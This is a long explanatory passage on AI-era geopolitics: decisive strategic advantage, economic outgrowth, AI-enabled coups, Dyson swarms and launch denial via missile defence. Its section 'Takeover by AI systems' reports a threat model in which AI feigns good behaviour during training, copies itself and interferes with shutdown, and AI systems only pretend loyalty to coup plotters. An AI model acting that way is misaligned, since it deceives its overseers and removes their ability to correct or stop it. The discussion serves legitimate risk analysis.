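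A much larger economy does not always bring control, either. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* reproduces an exchange in which Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out to Davidson that the American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's. The United States cannot dominate either country, because each can threaten it with nuclear weapons. Before 1945, a state's ability to resist coercion depended heavily on its economy. This is no longer true of a state that can retaliate after a nuclear attack, and Winter-Levy argued that even explosive growth in a rival's economy would not change that. Davidson agreed that leaving this out had been an oversight.

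No single ratio of wealth can define a decisive advantage. The forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that the concept depends on an agent's situation, so a technology that would have let someone rule the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. A 10 to 1 lead could well be decisive against countries without nuclear weapons, but even a 99 to 1 lead over nuclear-armed countries would be decisive only if the leader could use its wealth to disarm them or block their missiles.

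One reader of the essay suggested that a growing superpower would escape nuclear threats by moving most of its industry off Earth. That would support a different conclusion from Davidson's, because a leader that needs factories in space before it can ignore North Korean missiles does not yet have a decisive advantage on Earth, and others can still bargain while it builds them.

### Countries that depend on each other

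A country that stopped trading would have to make everything itself, and no country can now make advanced chips alone. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the chips' finest features, and the United States would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows before it could build its own.

Davidson replies that a leader might accept the loss of output. If the United States had more than half of world output and a sudden break in trade cut everyone's output to a third, it would still have more than half. It would recover in about 19 months if output doubled every year, or in 11 days if output doubled every week. The United States might also use the threat of a break to obtain a trade deal that left it on course to outgrow the others. Davidson finds it especially plausible that the leader would decouple gradually, so that its output never fell.

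This reply assumes that the break would hurt both sides equally. If the leader's output fell to a third while everyone else's fell only to half, a 60/40 lead would become a tie. At today's growth rates, recovering from a threefold fall would take nearly 40 years, so a leader could risk a break only once growth was already very fast. Until then, the countries that make essential parts have bargaining power. The Netherlands could not outgrow the United States, but it could ask for a share of the asteroids in return for ASML's machines. The share it could get would shrink as the United States learned to do without them.

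Davidson also considers the danger of setting a precedent. If 100 people have equal shares of the economy, 51 of them can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25, and so on, until only two people are left. Anyone who foresees this might refuse to join the first bloc.

People might accept the risk of another split, as those who stage coups do, or use AI to make binding promises not to split again. Davidson finds two other replies more persuasive. A shared ideology might hold a bloc of democracies together, because a smaller group of them may have no comparable cause that excludes the rest. And if the bloc is a single country, its government can stop half the economy from breaking away.

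The worry is serious for an alliance because the United States would make up just under half of the 50.5% bloc, and the United States and Canada together would make up a majority. After helping Washington outgrow China, European and Japanese leaders could see their own countries outgrown in the same way. They would be wise to settle their shares of space as a condition of joining. In response to the reply about governments, another reader asked why a government would keep its power over a wealthy elite if the rest of the population, on whose support it relied, became relatively poor.

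The objection Davidson finds most convincing is that countries behind the leader could copy its technology. The essay tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop the copying.

### A head start, and the case of a single company

The 50% threshold assumes that everyone gets the new technology at the same time, but an actor that starts early enough doesn't need a majority. If output elsewhere stayed constant, the United States would have to triple its output to match the rest of the world, which takes about 1.6 doublings. A country with 1% of world output would need about 6.6 doublings. With a doubling time of one month, a lead of about seven weeks would be enough for the United States, and about seven months for the smaller country. With a doubling time of one year, the smaller country would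 need to stay ahead for more than six and a half years.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario AI 2027, believes the doubling times could be short enough. In the discussion under Davidson's essay, he argued that China, or perhaps even Israel, could outgrow the rest of the world from a six-month lead if AI improved as fast as in that scenario and nobody attacked or blockaded the country. Davidson accepted the logic but thought it hard to know whether physical capital would double in under three months so early on.

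In an essay for Forethought, Davidson considers whether a single company could gain a decisive lead. The company would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI, perhaps by automating AI research before its rivals and then buying most of the world's AI chips. It would then control nearly all of the world's thinking power, but it would also need factories and robots. The world has roughly $400 trillion of productive capital, and no company could afford to buy even half of that. So the company would have to multiply its own capital before anyone else caught up in AI.

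Suppose one actor acquires $1 trillion of capital and has nine months to grow it. If the capital doubles every month, it reaches $512 trillion, more than the rest of the world has. But Davidson estimates that the doubling time just after AGI would be about a year, and at that pace the actor would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months.

In the LessWrong discussion, a commenter asked why the clock should start at AGI, when growth would be faster later, and calculated that an initial doubling time of 2.4 months would be enough if the pace of production doubled with every three doublings of capital. Davidson agreed that the clock should start when the burst of software improvement ends, since the company would by then have better AI and more experience with robots. The version Davidson came to find most plausible involves a six-month lead, $250 billion of capital and a doubling time that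 starts at one month and shortens. The capital would still have to grow 1,600-fold. Davidson now thinks this is more plausible than before, but would still bet against it.

People get better at making things by making more of them. If the rest of the world gets equally good AI while it still owns more capital than the leading company, it will build more machines the next time it doubles its capital than the company has ever built. It will learn more from building them and start doubling faster.

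Existing firms could also hold out for a large share of the profits. ASML, for example, might wait six months and deal with the leading company's nearest rival instead. Kokotajlo replied that the leader could hire ASML's employees, buy the firm or pay its suppliers to switch customers. Davidson thought that replacing ASML would still take many months, because it built its factories from years of its suppliers' output.

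The company's own government would have strong security reasons to intervene. As long as it can tax the company, break it up or take it over, the company's growth adds to the state's bargaining power, and talks over space remain talks between states. The Outer Space Treaty requires governments to authorize and supervise what their companies do in space. A company that produced more than the rest of the world combined could probably ignore this supervision, and then governments would have little to bargain with.

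### Weapons

Inventing a weapon that others cannot resist is a faster way to become dominant than economic growth. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) lists several ways in which a major power with superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost everything) might dominate the world. It might grow faster than everyone else, seize solar energy in space, stop other countries from developing powerful AI, or develop military technology that changed the balance of power as much as nuclear weapons did. The last two methods do not require half of the world's output.

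*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that the AI systems of one leading project will be able to do more thinking about military research in a few months than the rest of the world does in a decade. The resulting weapons need not be large. According to the paper, a deadly insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside one large aircraft hangar.

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Kokotajlo argued from historical cases that AI could produce a dominant power even if it improved gradually. Kokotajlo's later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* called one of the post's key arguments "importantly flawed" and presented an improved version. In the discussion with Davidson, Kokotajlo wrote that over roughly the last century, a lead of 20 years in military technology, or perhaps 40, would have let a small country beat a much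 larger one. If AI made progress 100 times faster, a six-month lead would be worth 50 years.

The analogy is weakest for nuclear weapons, because they stay dangerous for decades. A missile built in 1975 could still destroy a city today, however advanced the army defending it. Whoever invents a new weapon also has to manufacture it in quantity, and factories may not speed up as much as research does.

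*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers what would happen if a nuclear-armed state developed an effective missile defence. That state could attack first without fearing retaliation, even if its attack left some enemy missiles intact. A rival that saw this coming might feel pressure to strike before the defence was ready.

Both sides therefore have a reason to negotiate while the defence is incomplete, but the leader no longer has one once the defence works. A treaty dividing the asteroids would not protect the rival for long unless it also limited the defence or gave the rival the same technology.

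Anyone can see an economy growing 20-fold, but a government could hide a breakthrough in tracking a rival's missile submarines until using it. The rival might therefore go on bargaining over the Moon for months without knowing that its threats had become worthless.

### A seizure of power inside the leading state

A small group could also take over a state that is already ahead. Between 1950 and 2010 there were more than 200 successful coups, and their leaders all needed soldiers and officials to cooperate. Davidson and colleagues argue that advanced AI could remove this need. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems loyal to one person. The head of an AI company could build secret loyalties into systems that the army later bought. Or a few people could keep the best AI for themselves and use it to design weapons, plan strategy and break into military computers.

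In one scenario, a company automates its own research and then builds a huge base of factories and robots. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive orders the robots to make an army of tiny drones, which disable key military and government officials.

A coup of this kind gives its leaders control of one country. They would control the world only if that country already dominated the others or soon came to. The coup might help it become dominant by outgrowing the rest of the world. One obstacle to such growth is that thousands of competing firms want to sell their technology abroad. Rulers with obedient AI systems running the economy could forbid those sales, even if the whole country became poorer.

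A coup would leave the negotiation window open if other powers could still resist, but it would change who was bargaining. Courts, legislatures and voters make a democratic government's promises somewhat more credible because they can object when it breaks them. A ruler who has removed those checks would find it harder to reassure foreigners. Citizens would also lose their say over how to use the nation's share of space, even if the treaty that secured it survived.

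An international deal could make this worse. Davidson and colleagues note that outside powers could prevent coup leaders who control only one state from entrenching their rule forever, but that treaties against interference might themselves become permanent. If two governments promised never to meddle in each other's half of the Solar System, they might be protecting whoever seized power in either country. A careful agreement would therefore have to address coups as well as borders. Davidson and colleagues think that developers and governments could make the risk of a coup very low if they start early, for instance by giving several independent groups access to the best systems.

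### Takeover by AI systems

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes how AI systems might also take power for themselves. Developers now correct AI systems by noticing bad behaviour and penalizing it, which becomes harder once the systems can do things that people do not understand. A system with its own goals might behave well during training because it expects a better chance to pursue them later. By the time anyone noticed, it could have made many copies of itself and interfered with the means of shutting it down. There is no widely accepted way to prevent this.

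A human coup could lead to the same result. Davidson and colleagues expect that if the plotters relied on AI systems that only pretended to be loyal, the coup might succeed for a while, until the systems took over. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* thought a coup would make such a takeover much easier, because the plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power for them and could not easily use other people to control it.

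An AI takeover would close the negotiation window for every human government at once. A treaty that gave the United States and China half of the asteroids each would be useless to both, unless the AI systems happened to care about it. Rivals can insure each other against losing only if one of them wins and can share what it wins, and here neither would win. The two governments also have less to disagree about, because both would lose everything if AI systems took control. Each still wants the largest share of space it can get from the other, but both could gain from slowing down their most dangerous projects or letting each other inspect them, even if they never agreed on how to divide the Moon.

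## The case that space assets are the lasting source of advantage

The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and less than a billionth of that reaches Earth. If a country captured all the sunlight that falls on the planet, it could still double its energy supply another 31 times by collecting the rest. On the view that space assets are the lasting source of advantage, no victory on Earth is final while nearly all the Solar System's energy and material is unclaimed, and there is time to bargain until someone secures those resources.

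An older version of the argument is based on land area. In *The Long Run Geopolitics of Space Settlements*, Hopkins, writing as chief executive of the National Space Society, estimates that the Solar System contains enough material to build space habitats with a million times Earth's land area. Most people would then live in space. If they were at least as rich as people on Earth, their economy would be far larger, and Hopkins expects them to dominate in military power, technology and culture too. Contact with the Americas changed history even though it increased the land available to the Old World by only half.

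The comparison also shows a weakness in the argument. Spain and Portugal led much of the settlement of the Americas, but by 1830 both had lost nearly all their territory there. Settlers could likewise come to dominate the Solar System without benefiting the country that sent them, unless that country could keep control of what it built.

### How space could make a temporary lead permanent

Davidson's essay for Forethought on whether one country could outgrow the world has a second argument besides superexponential growth, which is that a country could seize resources that nobody owns yet. If raw materials were no obstacle, harnessing all of the Sun's energy could raise output about a billionfold. A country that used a temporary lead to take the whole Solar System would control more than 99.9% of all resources.

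Suppose the United States produces 90% of world output because its technology is far ahead. Eventually it will run out of important things to discover, and its growth will stop. Other countries can keep copying its technology until they catch up. If output then depended only on Earth's resources, and Americans owned a quarter of those, the American share would fall to 25%.

If the United States instead takes 90% of the Solar System while it is ahead, the others may still catch up in technology, but they will have only a tenth of the energy and material to use it on. Owning three-quarters of Earth will not help them, because the whole planet receives so little of the Sun's light. Davidson concludes that a country could make a temporary lead permanent even if it took no more than its proportional share of space.

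Space would therefore matter even if events on Earth decided who was ahead. If there were no space resources to claim, a country that had fallen behind would only need to survive until the leader stopped making new discoveries. Because there are, it has to secure a share before the leader claims them. A treaty that reserved half of the asteroids for others could keep the leader's advantage from becoming permanent.

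The argument is strongest for a leader that is rich but cannot coerce its rivals. If a country had 90% of world output, nuclear-armed rivals could still bargain with it, but it would get 90% of space resources just by mining at the pace its economy allowed. A leader that could disarm everyone else would need the asteroids less, because it could stop its rivals from catching up.

### Why ownership in space might last

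Empires on Earth have seldom lasted more than a few centuries, because rulers die, their successors want different things, new inventions upset the balance of power, and neighbours invade. William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that these causes of upheaval may not persist. If they don't, a permanent division of the stars is more plausible than the history of empires suggests.

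Advanced AI could remove several of these causes. A government could train an AGI to enforce a constitution, give it control of the police and army, and store copies of it in many places. If later versions seemed to drift from their purpose, the government could reload the original and have it check them. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. The same method might keep distant settlements loyal, which Spain and Portugal could not do. New inventions would also stop causing trouble once a civilisation had discovered nearly everything.

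Star systems could still change hands by invasion, unless they are as easy to defend as MacAskill and Moorhouse think. If they are that easy to defend, how they were first divided would have enormous consequences. Under a "finders keepers" rule, the groups that were most powerful when settlement began would stay powerful. An auction would favour whoever was richest when it was held. A committee might devise a fairer formula, but any mistake in it could last as long as the settlements did. Owners might later sell or give away some of their stars, but their final holdings would still depend heavily on their initial ones.

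This reasoning applies most clearly to stars, which are light-years apart. Light travels between Earth and the asteroid belt in well under an hour, so an attacker there would not face the same delays. Within the Solar System, an early owner's security would depend more on a large energy advantage over everyone else.

MacAskill also gives a reason to doubt that a leader needs space to make its power permanent. A world government that was secure for ten years could use that time to secure itself for another twenty, and use those twenty to secure another forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity", and thinks the point of no return could come well before anyone has the technology for permanent control. MacAskill also thinks an intelligence explosion would probably leave one country or coalition much stronger than all the others. If that is right, settling space may only extend an outcome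 already fixed on Earth.

### Whether space could create a lead

Davidson also concludes that space could make a country dominant that wasn't already, but only if the contest for it is winner-takes-all or close to it. A country with 60% of world output would normally expect to get about 60% of space. Other countries would have good reason to stop it from taking more, since they could foresee that it would later be able to overpower them. Davidson suggests that the leader might reassure them by credibly promising to respect their sovereignty, though the commitment problem would make that difficult.

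An early start could make the contest for space resources lopsided. Suppose two countries put factories in space that copy themselves at the same rate, neither attacks the other, and each keeps whatever it mines. The larger country starts with 60 factories and the smaller with 40. If they begin together, they will divide the available material 60 to 40. If the larger country begins one doubling earlier, it will have 120 factories when the smaller country arrives with 40, and it will get 75% of the material. With a head start of about 2.6 doublings, it will get 90%.

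The smaller country can benefit in the same way. If it starts four doublings early, it will have 640 factories to the larger country's 60 and get about 91%. So a winner-takes-all contest in space does not necessarily favour whoever is ahead on Earth. The likelihood of such an upset depends on how long a doubling takes and whether a stronger country would let it happen.

Davidson does not try to settle whether the contest would be winner-takes-all, though the essay calls it plausible.

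### Three stages of competition

Davidson's guess that growth on Earth might decide everything was a response to an essay posted online in November 2025, which makes the case for space in more detail. The essay describes three chances for one actor to take control of the long-term future. The first is to take control of Earth, probably through the most powerful AI or through self-replicating machines. If nobody does that, someone may take control of the Sun's energy by building a Dyson swarm. If nobody does that either, the last chance is to take control of the galaxy.

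The essayist roughly estimates that the long-term future has about a 70% chance of being settled on Earth and a 30% chance of being settled around the Sun, with almost no chance of being settled in the wider galaxy. These numbers are personal judgements, and the essayist told Davidson that the contest for the Sun might not matter very much. But they imply that if the contest isn't settled on Earth, it will almost always be settled by control of the Sun.

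The essayist gives the galaxy so little weight because the Sun is the best place to reach it from. Suppose one country sends a ship straight to Alpha Centauri while another starts building a Dyson swarm. The first country could push its ship with lasers, but the swarm's owner might later block the beam, and if the ship also needed a laser to slow down, it would then shoot past its destination. The swarm would also give its owner enough power to send out many faster ships.

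The essayist, like MacAskill, expects settled star systems to be easier to defend than to attack, and guesses that a defender would need only a fifth, or perhaps a twentieth, of the attacker's resources. A cloud of debris could absorb the first shots and alert the defender to more. An attacker 100 light-years away would have to aim using a view of the defences that was a century old, and news of any hit would take another century to return. But new settlers would have few defences for perhaps their first twenty years, and a rival that arrived soon after them might still win.

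The contest for the Sun's energy might favour a single winner. A builder can shade a rival's collectors by placing its own closer to the Sun. The rival can respond by moving closer still, until one of them cannot withstand the heat, so the builder whose design tolerates more heat may win outright. A builder with several times as much energy as its rival might also destroy the rival's collectors with lasers or missiles.

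Existing law might not give other countries a clear moment to object. The Parker Solar Probe already collects sunlight in orbit around the Sun, and Japan and the United States have kept material that their probes brought back from asteroids. In the essayist's scenario, transformative AI arrives in 2030 and greatly improves space robotics. One or two companies come to dominate asteroid mining, and one of them eventually starts turning some of its metal into solar panels to power more mining. By then it has a five-year lead, and nobody can catch up.

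### The model behind the Dyson swarm

The essayist's numbers build on *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), a paper meant to sharpen the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people see no sign of aliens. It does this by showing how easily one civilisation could spread between galaxies. Such a civilisation would need a great deal of power, so the paper works out how machines could take the planet Mercury apart and build a Dyson swarm from it.

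The swarm would consist mainly of thin mirrors at about Mercury's distance from the Sun. A complete sphere at that distance would have an area of 4.2 × 10²² square metres. Half of Mercury's mass would provide 3.92 kilograms of mirror for every square metre, enough for a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick.

In the model, machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. A third of the sunlight they collect becomes useful power. The machines use a tenth of this power to launch material into space, and the rest goes into refining the material or is lost. Half the material is suitable for new collectors. Each batch takes five years to process and place in orbit, and the new collectors then beam power back to Mercury so the machines can work faster.

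On these assumptions, the first square kilometre provides about 0.3 gigawatts for lifting. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury permanently takes about nine megajoules, so the machines can lift about 34 kilograms a second, or about a million tonnes a year. Half of that material is enough to make roughly 135 square kilometres of mirror. None of the mirror is ready to use for the first five years. After that, hundreds of square kilometres of new collectors start to enter service, and each square kilometre can supply as much power as the original array.

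Armstrong and Sandberg find that the available power rises in five-year steps at first, then grows smoothly and exponentially. Mercury disappears after 31 years and 85 days, with most of its mass leaving in the last four years. The final batch of collectors would take another five years to reach orbit, for a total of about 36 years. Growing from one square kilometre to the full sphere requires about 55 doublings, or one every seven to eight months. In the discussion under the essay, its author called the five-year construction time "essentially the doubling time". It is a delay, and the area can double much faster because each collector powers the construction of many others.

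With the finished swarm, the civilisation could launch probes towards every galaxy within reach. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that the launches would use at most six hours of the swarm's energy output if each probe carried a 30-gram replicator. This supports the essayist's claim that the galaxy would belong to whoever controlled the Sun.

The model is much less informative about a race. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that all of humanity wants to colonise the universe, so the model has only one builder, and nobody competes for Mercury or attacks the mirrors. The model includes the energy needed to refine metal but omits the time and material needed to build the refineries. Armstrong and Sandberg assume only that AI and self-replicating machines will plausibly become available over the next few millennia, and they do not predict that any of this will happen soon.

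They add that the details are not very important, since exponential growth will finish the swarm in a few cycles as long as the feedback loop works at all. That is a fair point about whether a civilisation could build a swarm, but in a race between two countries the details matter a great deal, because the doubling speed determines how far behind a late starter would be.

### The price of starting late

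According to the essayist, a builder's collecting area would grow about 80-fold in the first four years of the feedback loop and 150-fold in five. If a country or a rich individual started a swarm with $500 million, a rival that noticed four years later would need to invest $40 billion to catch up. The rival might be unable to manufacture and launch that much equipment in time, however much it was willing to spend.

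An 80-fold increase in four years means a doubling every 7.6 months, which fits the Mercury model. Steady growth at that rate would give almost 240-fold after five years instead of 150-fold, so the essayist's own version of the model must grow unevenly at first. The multiplier changes enormously with the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Investment needed to draw level one year late | Investment needed to draw level four years late |
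|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4,096 times the original | about 280 trillion times |
| 7.6 months | 3 times | 80 times |
| 1 year | 2 times | 16 times |
| 5 years | 1.15 times | 1.7 times |

At the essayist's rate, a rival who started a year late could still catch up, and even $40 billion is less than two years of NASA's recent budgets. With monthly doublings, however, almost no one could catch up with the first builder after a year's delay.

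A latecomer might also accept less than an equal share. If it invested the same $500 million four years late, and both swarms kept growing peacefully, it would end up with a little over 1% of the total, which is still millions of times the sunlight that reaches Earth. Its greatest danger would be that the first builder, with 80 times its power, would take that 1% as well.

The essayist also writes that a thousandth of a Dyson swarm would generate 700 million times more energy than Earth. This figure is wrong on any natural reading. A thousandth of the Sun's output is about 4 × 10²³ watts, which is about two million times the sunlight that Earth intercepts and about 20 billion times the 18.5 terawatts that people used in 2019. A ratio of 700 million would be roughly right if a complete swarm turned a third of the Sun's light into power and the comparison were with the sunlight that Earth intercepts.

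The mistake barely weakens the argument. Even a thousandth of a swarm would collect two million times the sunlight that reaches Earth, giving its owner far more energy than everyone on the planet combined. The owner would also be close to finishing the swarm, with only ten of the 55 doublings left.

### Whether a weaker country could overtake through space

The essay's boldest claim is that a country trailing far behind on Earth could start a Dyson swarm and overtake the leader. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting as kokotajlod, agreed that Dyson swarms were extremely important but thought the essayist was looking at the wrong growth curve. Anyone able to build self-replicating industry in space could presumably build it on Earth too, so every country with the technology would be racing to expand its whole economy. Kokotajlo argued that no such country would wait even a year, because that delay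 could be decisive, and he compared waiting to the United States deciding today not to let its economy grow for a century.

The likely growth rates support this objection. According to *The industrial explosion*, robot factories on Earth could copy themselves about once a year with present physical technology if AI did all the thinking. The doubling time in the Mercury model is seven to eight months, which is only somewhat faster. Space differs from Earth mainly in how long growth could continue.

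Suppose the leader's economy is ten times as large as a weaker country's, and the weaker country spends 1% of a year's output on starting a swarm. Four years later, the leader would have to invest 80 times as much to match the swarm, which is 8% of the leader's annual output at the start. If the leader's economy on Earth had doubled every year, it would be 16 times larger by then, and the same investment would take only 0.5% of its annual output. A swarm gains on an economy on Earth only as fast as the difference between their growth rates, so the leader could ignore it for several years and still catch up.

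But once growth on Earth slows, the swarm pulls ahead at its full growth rate, and the leader loses more with each further year of delay. The essayist made a similar point to Davidson, suggesting that an early start in space might help in the long run because growth on Earth would eventually reach a limit. If that limit came before anyone had won a decisive advantage, a weaker country might have a chance.

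In reply to Kokotajlo, the essayist listed several ways a weaker country might get far enough ahead. It might already own mines and factories in space, or it might build slowly and in secret. It might invest so much that others would think it reckless, because the spending would weaken its economy and security on Earth. Or its rivals might be too busy fighting for survival to spare anything for space. In that last case, nobody would yet have a decisive advantage on Earth, so the negotiation window would still be open even on the Earth-first view.

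Existing mines would be the most useful of these advantages if AGI came late. A company with thousands of machines in the asteroid belt could put the new AI to work there immediately, while everyone else was still building rockets. But no such industry exists today, and it seems much more plausible that one would develop before AGI if AGI arrives near 2060 than near 2030.

Secrecy is less plausible. The essayist gives only a 20% chance that anyone could hide a swarm of collectors, and not for long. The essayist suggests that a builder could pass off its first collectors as the power supply for an ordinary mine. Very thin collectors might be almost invisible from Earth at the right angle, and the Sun's glare would hide an asteroid on its far side. The 80-fold advantage would require four years of secrecy, unless rivals saw the swarm and failed to respond.

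Another commenter pointed out that most of the necessary technology does not exist. The commenter wrote that the small, poorly funded groups now studying how to use materials in space are about as close to building a self-replicating factory in the asteroid belt as a medieval blacksmith was to building a modern battery plant. A programme larger than Apollo might close the gap faster, but everyone would notice it. The builders would also have to send power and data across interplanetary distances and protect their machines from radiation. AI may solve these problems quickly, though it is hard to say how quickly. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* observes that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but have rarely worked out how difficult a Dyson sphere would be to build.

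The essayist argued that someone who owned a Dyson swarm and had AGI to run it would have little to fear from a larger economy on Earth, but conceded that they would have reason to fear a superintelligence there. The claim that a swarm beats everything on Earth therefore holds only if its owner's AI is nearly as good as anyone else's. A country far behind on Earth would probably be behind in AI too, and it would need to protect its machines from hacking and sabotage for years before they produced much power.

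Still, the essayist maintains that economic strength on Earth is only a means to an end, because no amount of it could compete with a finished swarm. A strong country could use it to build a swarm first, or to keep everyone else out of space. If it could keep everyone else out, a weaker country would be unable to get a head start.

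## The case that control of launch and orbit decides the matter

The machines people need to build anything in space have to be launched from Earth, at least until factories there can make them. A country capable of launch denial, which means preventing others from reaching space while keeping one's own access, would not have to hurry to reach the asteroids before others.

On this view, people who dispute whether Earth or space is decisive should draw the line between them a few hundred kilometres up, where thousands of satellites already fly. A country could take control of those orbits years before anyone mined an asteroid, and it might not need a large share of the world's economy to do so. Marcuzzi and Terzi (2026), in *Outsourcing the final frontier*, a working paper from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, put the whole space economy at just over $600 billion, about half of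 one percent of world output. The time to bargain might therefore run out while the losing side was still rich, independent and safe from invasion.

The United States is the obvious candidate to control launch and orbit. SpaceX could give the country around 99% of global launch capacity once its new Starship rocket is flying, according to the summary of Forethought's podcast episode *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance* (2026). In the episode, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss whether the United States could then lock its rivals out of space.

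### One company's rockets

Marcuzzi and Terzi calculate that SpaceX launched close to 80% of the mass that reached orbit in 2025, up from less than 10% in 2014. SpaceX also accounted for 94% of the American total, which implies that the United States launched about 85% of the world's. In China, the state-owned China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation had 93% of the domestic market.

To raise its share of payload to orbit from 85% to 99%, the United States would have to launch about 17 times as much as it does today, assuming other countries' launches stayed the same. It now launches nearly six tonnes for every tonne that other countries launch, and it would have to launch 99. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), a research note by Fin Moorhouse, puts the world's payload to orbit in 2024 at about 2,000 tonnes. On that basis, other countries launch about 300 tonnes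 a year and the United States would need to launch nearly 30,000, which would take about 200 Starship flights a year at 150 tonnes each.

SpaceX wants both stages of Starship to return to the launch site and fly again, but it has not achieved this yet. The rocket first reached orbit on 28 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught by launch tower* (2026). On its next flight, on 13 November, it released 26 Starlink internet satellites. After 22.5 hours the upper stage returned to Texas, where the launch tower caught it for the first time (Aviation Week's *Starship Flight 15 Ends With First Ship Tower Catch* (2026)). SpaceX called off the booster catch and brought the booster down in the Gulf of Mexico, as Dinner (2026) reported in *SpaceX launches Starship on ambitious 22-hour Flight 15 test*. The company has recovered three boosters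 of the original version and reflown two of them, but it has not yet recovered one of the current version.

Even so, Starship is already useful. Those 26 satellites added as much data capacity as ten Falcon 9 launches of the older model. November was the first month in four years in which SpaceX flew no Falcon 9 Starlink missions, and *A vision of the future* (Wall, 2026) presents this as a sign of what is coming. The 99% estimate still depends on SpaceX reusing both stages frequently, and on China not building a comparable rocket in the meantime.

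There are reasons to expect SpaceX's lead to last. A reusable rocket pays for itself only if it flies often, and for decades too few customers wanted launches. SpaceX solved this by becoming its own customer, and 72% of its launches in 2025 carried Starlink satellites. The company learned from frequent flights how to launch more cheaply, which let it add more satellites. Marcuzzi and Terzi put its lead over competitors at about ten years.

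But a large share of launches does not prevent others from launching. The Bennett School paper compares SpaceX with the East India companies, the chartered firms that ran Europe's trade with Asia, and the comparison suggests that a dominant carrier can lose its lead. Portugal led the trade round the Cape of Good Hope in the sixteenth century, followed by the Dutch and later the British, and none of them could stop rivals from sailing merely by owning more ships.

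The main risk the paper identifies is that states come to depend on such companies. One firm, SpaceX, accounts for most of the American lead in launch, and the government has little reason to restrain it while competing with China. After a personal quarrel with Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, President Trump threatened to cancel the company's government contracts. Musk threatened in return to retire the Dragon capsule, which would have cut the United States off from the International Space Station.

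A foreign government bargaining with Washington would have to consider whether SpaceX would respect any agreement. The Dutch East India Company worked to undermine its own government's reconciliation with Portugal, and for decades it resisted a settlement with England over its killing of English merchants at Ambon. Marcuzzi and Terzi suggest that the United States could attach conditions to its launch contracts, keep a second supplier in business, put a government representative on SpaceX's board or buy a minority stake in the company.

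Comparing SpaceX to the East India companies probably overstates SpaceX's independence. Those companies had their own armies, months from home by ship, whereas SpaceX launches from American soil, where the government could quickly seize its pads, though running them would be harder. Britain did not take direct control of its company's Indian territories until 1858, more than 250 years after granting the charter. An industrial explosion would leave a government far less time to correct the mistake of letting a company hold too much power.

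### How a missile defence could stop space rockets

To keep rivals out of space, a country would need a way to destroy their rockets or make launches hopeless. The podcast discusses the space-based interceptors planned for Golden Dome, the missile defence that Trump ordered in January 2025. Each interceptor is a satellite that carries a small, fast vehicle. When sensors detect the heat of a missile's engines, the vehicle rams the missile before the engines burn out.

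A rocket carrying a satellite produces a hot plume and climbs out of the atmosphere, as a missile does. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, a September 2026 report by Stein, Lewis and Lair for the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI), considers a system that fires within 15 seconds of a launch. People would have almost no time to decide anything, and the system might shoot down peaceful space launches by mistake. A government could presumably use the same system to shoot them down deliberately.

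The number of interceptors depends mostly on how long the target's engines burn. Satellites in low orbit cannot hover over one place, so at any moment most of them are too far away to help. In simplified form, the FPRI calculation is

N = n × 4z(R/r)²

Here N is the number of interceptors in orbit, n is the number of missiles fired together, R is the Earth's radius, r is the distance an interceptor can cover before burnout, and z is the fraction of a hemisphere's surface between the equator and the highest defended latitude.

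If a North Korean missile burns for 100 seconds and the defence needs 30 seconds to react, an interceptor flying at 4 kilometres a second has 70 seconds left and can cover 280 kilometres. With z at about 0.68, the formula gives roughly 1,400 interceptors for each missile, or 5,600 for a base with four launchers. This agrees with the report's figure of more than 5,000.

A rocket bound for orbit is a much easier target. Starship's upper stage finished its first burn just over eight minutes after lift-off. The table applies the formula to a Chinese space launch with a burn of that length, with two minutes for the defender to decide whether to fire.

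| Target | Time left to reach it | Distance an interceptor can cover | Interceptors in orbit per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-burning North Korean missile | 70 seconds | 280 km | about 1,400 |
| Chinese silo-based missile | 160 seconds | 640 km | about 270 |
| Chinese rocket to orbit | 360 seconds | 1,440 km | about 50 |

The formula is crude because it ignores the time an interceptor needs to accelerate and assumes that every shot hits. If China launched 20 rockets at once, the United States would need about 1,000 interceptors. But a blockade still takes far fewer satellites than a defence against a large nuclear attack.

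A blockade can also tolerate more failures than a missile defence. If one warhead in ten gets through, several cities may be destroyed, whereas few companies or governments would keep launching if they lost nine rockets in ten. The exception is a rocket carrying machines that can copy themselves. If one such cargo reached an asteroid and the machines began copying themselves, they might eventually make up for all the lost cargoes, so the blockading country would have to find and stop them.

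### What Golden Dome has built

By late 2026, contractors had tested components on the ground but had not begun flight-testing the interceptors. The Space Force is developing the interceptors through a prize competition with four milestones, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). In August, General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, announced that 12 contractors had passed the first milestone. They had variously shown that they could send data from sensors to interceptors and that their propulsion worked. The firms developing prototypes include Anduril, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman (Jamison, *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors*, 2026).

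Flight tests should begin in 2027, and each team that passes will earn $126 million. The Space Force expects to pay $3.2 billion in prizes altogether, and would order a full constellation only if Guetlein's office judged it feasible. Golden Dome's first large-scale tests focused on software and command systems, as DefenseScoop reported in *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026).

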